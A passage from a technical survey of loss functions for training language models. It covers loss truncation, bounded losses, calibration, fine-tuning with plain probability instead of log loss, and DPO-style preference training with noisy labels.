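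For headlines, they set c at 0.6. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, based partly on human ratings. A higher overall score means the headlines are harder to tell from those written by people. Beam search looks for the most probable headline instead of drawing at random.

| Training and sampling | Overall | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, plain sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Log loss, top-p at 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
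| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Loss truncation, plain sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Loss truncation improved quality and reduced diversity less than top-p sampling did. When Kang and Hashimoto also kept only the headlines the model found most probable, crowd workers rated their factual accuracy 3.79 on average, compared with 3.51 for beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. The human score is low because many human headlines contain outside facts. About 35% of the examples were faulty, so dropping 60% must also have removed many sound headlines, and Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that the method favours headlines that are easy to predict.

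### Later attempts to shrink the tail

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, also aimed to reduce total variation distance, but without dropping whole examples. They compared how strongly each loss raises the model's probability for a training text. Log loss weights this effect by 1 divided by the model's probability for the text, so a text with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. Total variation uses 1 divided by the text's true probability, which gives a weight of 10 if that probability is 0.1. The weight is zero if the model already overestimates the text's probability.

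Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Ji and colleagues used the observed word in their place. The distance from the model's forecast to the observed word is 1 − q, where q is the probability of that word. This is half of the mean absolute error used on image classifiers, so it rewards exaggeration. To reduce the noise from relying on a single word, they mixed in the model's own forecast. The gradient of their loss is the same as that of

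−ln(γ + (1 − γ)q)/(1 − γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. Near γ = 0 this is log loss, and near γ = 1 it is 1 − q. At γ = 0.1 the penalty can't exceed 2.56. If only two words could come next, the best report for the rarer one is then zero whenever its true probability is below 9%.

This loss can therefore remove the tail during training, but it removes rare, valid words as well as mistakes. Ji and colleagues report that it produced better translations, summaries and long texts than log loss. They also set a minimum weight for each word, because an untrained model gives every word a low probability and would otherwise learn slowly. By the same algebra, this minimum restores a weaker form of the unlimited penalty.

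Training can also shrink the tail without a cap. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using variants of log loss. One variant penalized probability outside the model's 100 likeliest tokens. Another pulled harder towards the right token, which made the forecasts more concentrated. Models trained with either variant reached about the same log loss on text as ordinarily trained models, and they improved more with size. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, models that started with more concentrated forecasts did better than those that started with flatter ones. This contradicts the common intuition that flatter forecasts help a model explore different solutions.

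### Why pretrained models are often calibrated

Reserving a little probability for unlikely words does little harm to calibration on short answers. A model that wrongly moves 2% of its probability to unsuitable words understates the probability of a one-word answer by at most two percentage points. Pretrained models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, even though they are far from perfect predictors.

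*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on whether adjusting a model's stated probabilities could improve its score. Suppose a model states 70% on a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. Changing every 70% to 60% would lower its Brier score by 0.01 and its log loss by 0.023. Some rule of this kind can improve a strictly proper score whenever a model is miscalibrated, but not when it is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model can therefore still be far from the best possible forecaster.

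Real networks come only close to this condition, so Błasiok and colleagues proved an approximate version. They considered smooth adjustments, which change similar probabilities by similar amounts, and defined the gap as the largest improvement that any of them could make. They measured miscalibration by the smooth calibration error s, a relative of ECE. For squared error,

s² ≤ gap ≤ 2s.

If no smooth adjustment to a model's predictions could reduce its squared error by more than 0.0001, its calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss when the adjustments apply to the logits.

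The remaining step is an informal argument that a few extra layers of a network could carry out any such adjustment, so a well-trained deep network has probably made it already. Simpler models may be unable to make it. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a number line and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, a half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so it is badly miscalibrated even at its lowest log loss. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

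The argument also requires that no adjustment improves the loss on new data. The image classifiers of 2017 didn't meet this condition, because their log loss on new images rose late in training. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text stays close to their training loss.

### Calibration over meanings

Users care whether a language model's answer is right, but the model predicts tokens, so it divides its probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration extends to meanings. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked how often that group was right.

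One study ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Many models further trained for chat were overconfident. In one family, a version trained on example responses with log loss stayed better calibrated than a version that also went through preference training, which doesn't use a proper scoring rule.

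Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about adjustments to explain this. If a model gives its most likely meaning a 70% probability but is right 60% of the time, it could lower its log loss by making every phrasing of that meaning less likely. It would have to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it had written an answer, so it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at each meaning.

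This suggests that calibration should fail when a model has to reason its way to an answer, and on mathematics problems it did. Pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. On the easier set of problems, a model's most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of its attempts gave that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. Their full explanation is still a conjecture, since they proved only some of its steps.

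### Would a bounded proper score give the same result?

In theory, capping the penalty shouldn't destroy calibration. Błasiok and colleagues' basic result covers every strictly proper score, and Nakkiran and colleagues show that the link between calibration and adjustments holds for any proper loss. But the adjustments depend on the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues show only for log loss that a model could easily make them token by token.

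Scoring whole texts with the Brier score is also impractical, because it requires the probability of every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Log loss requires only the probability of the text that occurred. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by applying the Brier score to each token and adding up the results. The total is still best when the model gives the true probability of every next token.

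Bounded scores, however, reward a model much less for giving unlikely tokens accurate probabilities. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 possible tokens, where the target probability is 90.1% for one token and 0.1% for each of the others. The table's three columns show expected losses for a model that matches the target and one that puts 100% on the first token. The spherical score is another bounded, strictly proper score, which compares the directions of the forecast and target vectors.

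| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score (sum form) | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 0.778 | 0.1881 | 0.0989 |
| 100% on one token | infinite | 0.1980 | 0.0990 |

The target here came from label smoothing, which Shao and colleagues found could have little effect on models trained on the bounded scores. They added a log penalty for tokens whose probability fell below the smoothed target. The bounded scores would give a similarly weak incentive to assign accurate probabilities to words that really are rare. A model pretrained on the Brier score might be as well calibrated as one trained on log loss for the answers it rates most likely, but give much less accurate probabilities for unusual words.

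The evidence on this is thin. Shao and colleagues found that switching to the Brier or spherical score could improve translations and summaries, including those of LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But they found pretraining too expensive, so they used these bounded scores on the LLaMA models only for instruction tuning. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) extends squared scoring to models that generate text through continuous vectors, but it also only trains existing models further.

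### The default guess on unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning data often includes questions about things the model never learned in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model can still lower its loss on these questions by learning one guess that suits them all. It then gives that guess when asked other unfamiliar questions.

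They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, measuring unfamiliarity by the pretrained model's log loss on the right answer. In one training set, the target answers were evenly divided among A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% for B and 50% for C. On the second training set's unfamiliar questions, predicting 50% for B and 50% for C gives a log loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for predicting 25% for each letter.

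This default doesn't depend on the unlimited penalty. Under any strictly proper score, the best single forecast for a group of questions gives each answer its frequency in the group. If the unfamiliar answers were 60% B and 40% C, log loss and the Brier score would both lead to a default of 60% B and 40% C. The improper loss 1 − q would lead to a default of 100% B.

On open questions, a model that hedges as log loss requires can still produce false statements. If it spreads its probability evenly over 200 plausible names, each answer it writes states a single name and is wrong at least 99.5% of the time. Kang and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where a model fine-tuned on the correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When they changed the training answers to "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions only, the model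 increasingly said that instead. It mattered which questions had that label, because a third model trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, assigned without regard to familiarity, abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Reinforcement learning also produced a default response, which depended on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four choices loses 1.75 points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, they abstained, which is the better choice under these rewards whenever the chance of being right is below 60%.

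Kang and colleagues found that models trained to judge whether answers are correct also have defaults. If the unfamiliar training examples were all correct, the grader tended to approve unfamiliar answers, and if they were all wrong, it tended to reject them. To test the effect on longer texts, they used two graders to train Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries. One grader had learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, which included facts that Llama 2 didn't know. The other had learned from Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so its default was a low grade.

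| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the second grader produced at least as many true facts as the model fine-tuned on examples, and far fewer false ones. Its answers on obscure subjects were less detailed. For a little-known puppet show, its answer described only a series of short films with puppets, while the other model's answer included a made-up small yellow dog and its owner.

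## Fine-tuning language models with log loss or with plain probability

Fine-tuning on example answers normally uses the same log loss as pretraining. Since 2025, several research groups have tried dropping the logarithm and training the model to maximize the plain probability of each token in the example. If q is the probability the model gives to that token, the loss is 1 − q, which never exceeds 1. Papers usually write the loss as −p, using p for the same probability and leaving out the constant 1. The 1 − q form is half of the mean absolute error used to train image classifiers on data with wrong labels.

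*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reached this loss through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers. The paper treats log loss as a reward equal to 1 divided by the answer's probability, so the least likely answers earn very large rewards. Multiplying each token's log loss by the token's current probability removes this imbalance. Training treats that multiplier as a constant, so the gradient is the same as that of 1 − q.

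### How hard each loss pushes

As with the earlier losses, the push on the right token's logit is the slope of the loss times q(1 − q). The slope is 1/q in size for log loss and 1 for plain probability, so the pushes are 1 − q and q(1 − q), respectively. Log loss therefore pushes 1/q times as hard, which is 100 times as hard when the right token has a probability of 1%.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes each loss by the target distribution it implies. The gradient of log loss at each logit is the token's probability minus its target. Subtracting another loss's logit gradient from the model's probabilities therefore gives the target that would produce the same gradient under log loss. If the model gives the example's token probability q, the target implied by plain probability is 2q − q² for that token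 and (1 − q) times the current probability for each other token.

| Probability of the example's token | Implied target, plain probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 99% |

Under log loss, the implied target for the correct token is always 100%. Under plain probability, a correct token at 1% has a target of only 2%, so the model's probabilities hardly change. This target rises as the model learns, unlike the fixed target in label smoothing, but the early stages can be very slow. Suppose a model with a single logit chooses between two tokens and trains with a step size of 1. To raise the correct token from 1% to 50%, it needs about 6 steps with log loss and 110 with plain probability. Starting from 0.01%, it needs about 10 steps with log loss and 10,000 with plain probability.

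### What the model already knows

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the better loss depends on how much the model knows before fine-tuning. It used the generalized cross-entropy formula, (1 − qᵃ)/a, with values of a up to 10. Setting a = 1 gives plain probability, and larger values favour already likely tokens even more. Its tests covered eight pretrained models and 27 benchmarks in seven domains.

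To estimate a model's prior knowledge, Li and colleagues measured the average probability it gave, before fine-tuning, to the tokens in the training answers. The average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 for medicine, and 0.01 to 0.07 for puzzles based on pictures made of keyboard characters. The table shows average accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Domain and model | Log loss | Plain probability |
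|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 0% |

Results in other domains fit this pattern. A model that already knew a lot about programming scored 77.8% when fine-tuned with plain probability and 74.7% with log loss. Log loss was better in seven languages that the models hardly knew, such as Wolof and Yoruba, where LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 16.1% with log loss and 11.5% with plain probability. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the same general instructions, once with each loss, and compared their answers. The version trained on plain probability won 41% of the comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion.

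In mathematics, Li and colleagues traced most of the damage from log loss to the tenth of training tokens with the lowest initial probability. When they kept log loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.0%, almost as high as with plain probability. A worked solution is one of many ways to solve a problem, so a token with a low probability under a capable model may be an arbitrary choice of wording or a mistake. In the puzzles, nearly all the tokens are unlikely at first, so a loss that hardly raises their probabilities teaches the model very little.

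Part of the gain in mathematics may come from how the researchers sampled answers rather than from better mathematical ability. They sampled 16 answers per problem directly from the model's probabilities, whereas in the medical and puzzle tests the model always chose its most likely token. Training with plain probability concentrates the model's forecasts, so the model should sample fewer unsuitable tokens, much as it would with truncated sampling.

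### Faulty examples

Log loss can also be better for a model that already knows a subject well, so prior knowledge doesn't fully explain which loss works better. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 82% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on correct answers, it scored 95.0% with log loss and 93.4% with plain probability. When Li and colleagues made some of the training answers wrong, it scored 91.6% with plain probability and 27.0% with log loss, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. They describe the added noise as small, so the large drop with log loss is surprising.

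Their mathematical argument also depends on faulty examples. It compares how fast each loss reduces the model's expected error at the start of training, under simplifying assumptions. For a model that has no useful knowledge and gives every token the same probability, log loss is faster. For a strong model, plain probability is faster only if enough of the training tokens are wrong, because log loss is still faster on correct tokens, where it always pushes harder in the right direction. The case for plain probability is therefore strongest when the model's predictions are more reliable than the examples.

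### Long reasoning traces

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that training with plain probability can fail on long worked solutions, even in mathematics. They fine-tuned four models on three sets of solutions, with average lengths of 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The longest solutions came from a model that reasons at length before answering, and they often included words such as "wait" and "alternatively" where the model changed its approach. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

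| Model | Short, log loss | Short, plain probability | Long, log loss | Long, plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 37.4% | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 33.9% | 46.4% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 21.8% | 30.3% | 23.3% |

On the medium-length solutions, plain probability was ahead by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

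Yu and colleagues attribute this to long solutions containing more tokens that are unlikely but important, such as those where the reasoning backtracks or stops. A model trained with plain probability learns little from these tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged about 29,000 tokens after training on the long solutions with plain probability, compared with 14,000 after log loss, which suggests that the model had not learned when to stop. Llama's answers were also much longer with plain probability. But Qwen3-4B's were only half as long as with log loss, so a failure to stop can't explain its lower accuracy. It may instead have failed to learn the long style of reasoning.

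The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short solutions came from a different source and the models trained on them for one pass instead of three. Yu and colleagues also used the same training settings for both losses. Still, the reversal on long solutions appeared in all four models.

### Losses that adapt to each token

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) points out that many of the newer methods amount to log loss with a different weight on each token. A weight based only on the token's probability can't separate tokens the model may need to learn from errors it correctly rates as unlikely, because both can have a probability of 1%.

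Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, tried to tell these cases apart by looking at the other tokens. Their method, DEFT, uses the formula (1 − qᵃ)/a but sets a separately for each token, by squaring the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary and adding up the results. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 1%, a is 0.01 and the push is close to that of log loss. If the example's token has 1% and another token has 95%, a is about 0.9 and the push is around 60 times weaker than that of log loss. As LLaMA-3.1-8B trained, the average a rose from about 0.65 to 0.95 on mathematics, and from 0.04 to 0.45 on the puzzles.

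Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.6% in mathematics when fine-tuned with DEFT, 35.8% with plain probability and 23.5% with log loss. Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.0% of the puzzles with DEFT, 0.8% with log loss and none with plain probability. Li and colleagues had reported 35.2% for log loss with the same model and type of puzzle, so the result seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

Xie and colleagues' method, Target-SFT, changes the target directly. It gives the example's token a share q of the target and divides the rest according to a blend of the model's own probabilities and a teacher model's. The teacher was usually an instruction-tuned version of the same model. When the model gives the example's token a low probability, it therefore learns mostly from the blend, whereas plain probability would teach it almost nothing.

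Target-SFT had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset that Xie and colleagues tested. These are three of them.

| Model and training data | Log loss | Plain probability | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 16.7% | 32.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 | 40.6% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medicine | 47.4% | 38.6% | 47.7% |

The teacher gives Target-SFT information that the other two losses don't have. On OpenR1, a set of mathematical solutions written by a reasoning model, ordinary distillation from the same teacher already reached 47.4%. Log loss also beat plain probability on OpenR1, even though the model specialized in mathematics. A model's knowledge of a subject therefore isn't a reliable guide to which loss will work better.

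The medical result for plain probability is also seven points below the one Li and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset. Xie and colleagues used a larger step size for this model and sampled its answers at random, so small differences between losses may not hold in a different setup.

### Why plain probability rewards certainty

Plain probability is bounded but not proper, and it rewards exaggeration just as mean absolute error does. Suppose 60% of example solutions continue with "So" at some point and 40% with "Thus". A model that gives these words their true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.40 for a model that gives "So" a probability of 100%.

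The pushes on the model's logit lead to the same conclusion. If q is now the probability of "So", the average upward push under log loss is 0.6 − q, which is zero when q is 0.6. Under plain probability it is 0.2q(1 − q), which is positive for any q between 0 and 1. Training on enough examples with plain probability would move the model towards certainty, although more and more slowly.

Certainty about "So" is harmless, but the same calculation applies when 60% of example answers to a medical question give one diagnosis and 40% give another. A model fine-tuned with plain probability would learn to give the first diagnosis with complete confidence. By contrast, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that fine-tuning with log loss encourages calibration when the training examples are representative of the task.

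Wang and colleagues overlook this difference in one of their theorems, which treats honest probabilities as the best report for every value of a. At a = 1, their formula gives a minimum loss of 0.48 in the 60/40 example, but forecasting the likelier outcome with certainty gives a loss of 0.40. Adapting a to each token, as DEFT does, doesn't remove the incentive to overstate confidence. With two possible tokens, DEFT on average always pushes the model towards certainty once the likelier token's true probability exceeds about 61%.

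These calculations predict overconfidence, but the experiments barely test for it. Li, Xie, Wang, Yu and their respective colleagues compared the losses mainly by accuracy or by which answers a judge preferred. None of them measured how well calibrated the resulting models were or how often those models abstained. A model fine-tuned for one pass over the data may also fall far short of the certainty that would minimize the loss.

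### Diversity and forgetting

*PriFT* (2026) provides more direct evidence that plain probability makes a model's answers less varied. It measured entropy, which is zero when a model gives one token all the probability and rises as the probability is spread out. After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was fine-tuned with the probability-weighted log loss from *On the Generalization of SFT*, a large share of tokens in 64 held-out answers had an entropy near zero. The model did well with only a few attempts at each problem, but gained less from further attempts than models trained with other methods.

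The alternative in *PriFT* bases each token's weight on the original pretrained model, so the weights don't change during training. This kept the forecasts more varied, and the 60/40 example suggests why. If the pretrained model also gave "So" 60% and "Thus" 40%, using those probabilities as weights would make the best report for "So" 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The weighting still exaggerates the probability of "So", but it no longer pushes the model to 100%.

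Yu and colleagues' results on medium-length solutions show a similar loss of variety in some models. The researchers recorded both the average accuracy of 16 attempts and the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

| Model | Average accuracy, log loss | Average accuracy, plain probability | Solved at least once, log loss | Solved at least once, plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
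| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 44.1% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 39.6% | 68.1% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% | 29.6% | 60.7% | 61.7% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. Training on plain probability made its individual attempts much more accurate but did not increase that share.

Log loss can reduce variety too. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning generally narrows the range of a model's answers. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the training examples and forgetting earlier knowledge.

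Advocates of plain probability hope that smaller updates on unlikely tokens will also protect what a model already knows. Wang and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics and then giving it ten medical tests. It averaged 43.1% after log loss, 44.1% after plain probability and 45.4% after DEFT. But the pretrained model had averaged 22.8%, so every version did better on the medical tests after training on mathematics. The small differences between them are weak evidence of how much each loss makes a model forget.

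## Reward models and preference training

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. After fine-tuning a model on examples, developers therefore often use preference training, which relies on such comparisons. The usual loss is again log loss, applied to predictions of which answer a human rater will choose. The unlimited penalty therefore applies to confident errors about the rater's choice, and the rater may be wrong about the facts.

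### Learning from pairs of answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard method. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single number, its reward, so that the rewards predict the raters' picks. The predictions use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If one answer's reward is higher than the other's by d, the predicted probability that the rater picks it is

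σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The training loss is log loss on the rater's actual choice, with the reward gap d as the logit.

| Reward gap | Predicted chance of the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 10.0 |

Contradictory labels keep a reward model's confidence finite, as they do for image classifiers. The score gap that minimizes log loss is infinite if a pair's label never varies, but ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, if 10% of the labels are reversed. In the second case, a gap of 6 would give an average loss of 0.60, compared with 0.33 at the best gap.

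The loss depends only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change it. Roitman points out that a single reward therefore isn't a probability that the answer is correct, and that using it as one requires a further calibration step. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested all the Bradley-Terry models on a public leaderboard, using questions with four candidate answers, one of them correct. Its chart shows only the ten best calibrated models, so a typical reward model is worse calibrated than the chart suggests.

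Reward models also learn from anything that helps predict a rater's choice. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how they exploit surface cues that predict the chosen answer in their training data. For example, if raters picked the longer answer 70% of the time, a reward model given only the lengths would do best under any strictly proper score by predicting a 70% chance that the longer answer was picked.

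### Direct preference optimization

Once the reward model is ready, developers train the chatbot to write answers that earn high rewards, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. They also penalize it, with strength β, for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. The best compromise between reward and penalty is to multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 2.2 higher than another's, its odds against the other rise ninefold when β is 1, but by only a quarter when β is 10.

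Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around to remove the need for a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward gap comes from how far the chatbot's own probabilities have moved. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one. The loss is

−ln σ(βh).

Suppose the reference model gave the rejected answer twice the probability of the chosen one, and the trained model gives the chosen answer twice the probability of the rejected one. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have risen from 1/2 to 2, a factor of four, so h is ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 80% and the loss is 0.22.

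DPO matched or beat PPO in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that openly available chatbots such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made DPO popular in late 2023. The excitement had moved to reinforcement learning by 2025 and to tool use by 2026.

### When preferences are nearly certain

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that near-certain preferences overwhelm the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If raters prefer one answer to another with probability p, the gap between the answers' Bradley-Terry rewards is ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. A rise in p from 99% to 99.9% widens the gap slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%. At 100%, the gap is infinite, so increasing the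 penalty's weight, β, makes no difference.

Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, three raters will choose it unanimously 51% of the time. With one rater per pair of answers, every preference looks unanimous.

Azar and colleagues think a separate reward model gives some protection because the gaps between its rewards stay finite in practice. Developers regularize reward models, and the models don't fit their training labels perfectly, so the penalty with strength β is weighed against finite rewards. DPO skips the separate reward model and loses this protection.

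Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), values an answer by the probability that raters prefer it, which can't exceed 1. This leads to the loss

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO therefore has a finite target for h, which is 0.5 when β is 1. The next table shows the best probability for answer A under each method, assuming A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each 50%.

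| Share of raters who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 55.5% | 59.9% | 51.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

A large β keeps DPO close to the reference model unless one answer wins every comparison. Azar and colleagues tested this case in a small simulation with three possible answers, one of which won all its comparisons. DPO became certain of that answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

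These simulations ran for 18,000 steps and did not involve a language model. The gap grows slowly once a model is confident, so shorter training may never get near the infinite optimum. For this reason, Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* studies training that stops after a limited number of steps. It finds that noisy labels still make models generalize less well. In a real network, pairs also share weights, so raters' disagreements over similar pairs can limit the gap on a pair with only one label, unless the network memorizes each label.

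*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which exaggerates close calls and understates clear ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. If both answers started at 10% and training reduced them to 0.0165% and 0.01%, they would almost exactly meet IPO's target for β = 1, even though nearly all their probability had moved to answers no rater had seen. *C-3DPO* (2025) cites several reports of DPO-style training lowering the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers.

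### Smoothed preference labels

Another way to get a finite gap is to keep log loss but assume that some labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe conservative DPO, which they credit to Mitchell. If ε is the assumed share of reversed labels, the loss is (1 − ε) times the DPO loss for the label as given, plus ε times the loss for the opposite label. This is label smoothing with two classes. With ε = 0.1, the prediction that minimizes the loss for a label that never varies is 90%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2.

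Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the second term instead of adding it, then divides the result by 1 − 2ε. If labels are reversed at random at rate ε, the average loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels. Conservative DPO therefore weakens DPO's upward push on the gap, while robust DPO strengthens it. With ε = 0.1 and a model that gives the labelled choice a probability of 90%, the push is 0.10 under DPO, zero under conservative DPO and 0.225 under robust DPO.

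The next table compares these methods with two bounded losses, using β = 1 throughout.

| Loss | Largest penalty | Best gap if labels never vary | Best gap if 10% are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (Bradley-Terry or DPO) | unlimited | infinite | 2.2 |
| Brier score | 1 | infinite | 2.2 |
| 1 minus the predicted probability | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | unlimited | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | unlimited | 2.2 | 1.5 |
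| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | unlimited | infinite | infinite |

A bounded loss limits the penalty for any one error, while a finite optimum keeps confidence from growing without limit. The table shows that a loss can have either property without the other. IPO's penalty has no limit, but its low target keeps the gap small. At a gap of 6, a reversed label produces a loss of 42 under IPO and 6 under DPO, but such a gap is unlikely under IPO. The Brier score caps the penalty but not the gap, as it does for image classifiers.

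### Tests with reversed labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a separate sentiment classifier to supply the true rewards and reversed 40% of the training labels at random. The table shows the average true reward after training. DPO and PPO both scored 0.99 when trained on correct labels.

| Method | Ordinary log loss | Conservative | Robust |
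|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

IPO scored 0.82. Conservative smoothing helped when used to train a reward model but hurt when used to train the chatbot directly. Robust DPO had an advantage because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in true reward, so the correct labels justified a large gap. With 40% of labels reversed, the best gap under ordinary DPO is only 0.4.

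They also tested the methods on dialogue, measuring how much training raised a model's win rate against the answers raters had chosen. For Llama 2 7B, the improvement was 46% with DPO, 39% with conservative DPO and 51% with robust DPO, but these figures don't measure calibration.

According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, but that figure includes ambiguous preferences as well as mistakes. If raters split 70 to 30 because their tastes differ, the split is useful information. DPO would learn a gap of 0.85 from it, while robust DPO with ε = 0.3 would treat the minority's choices as errors and push towards certainty.

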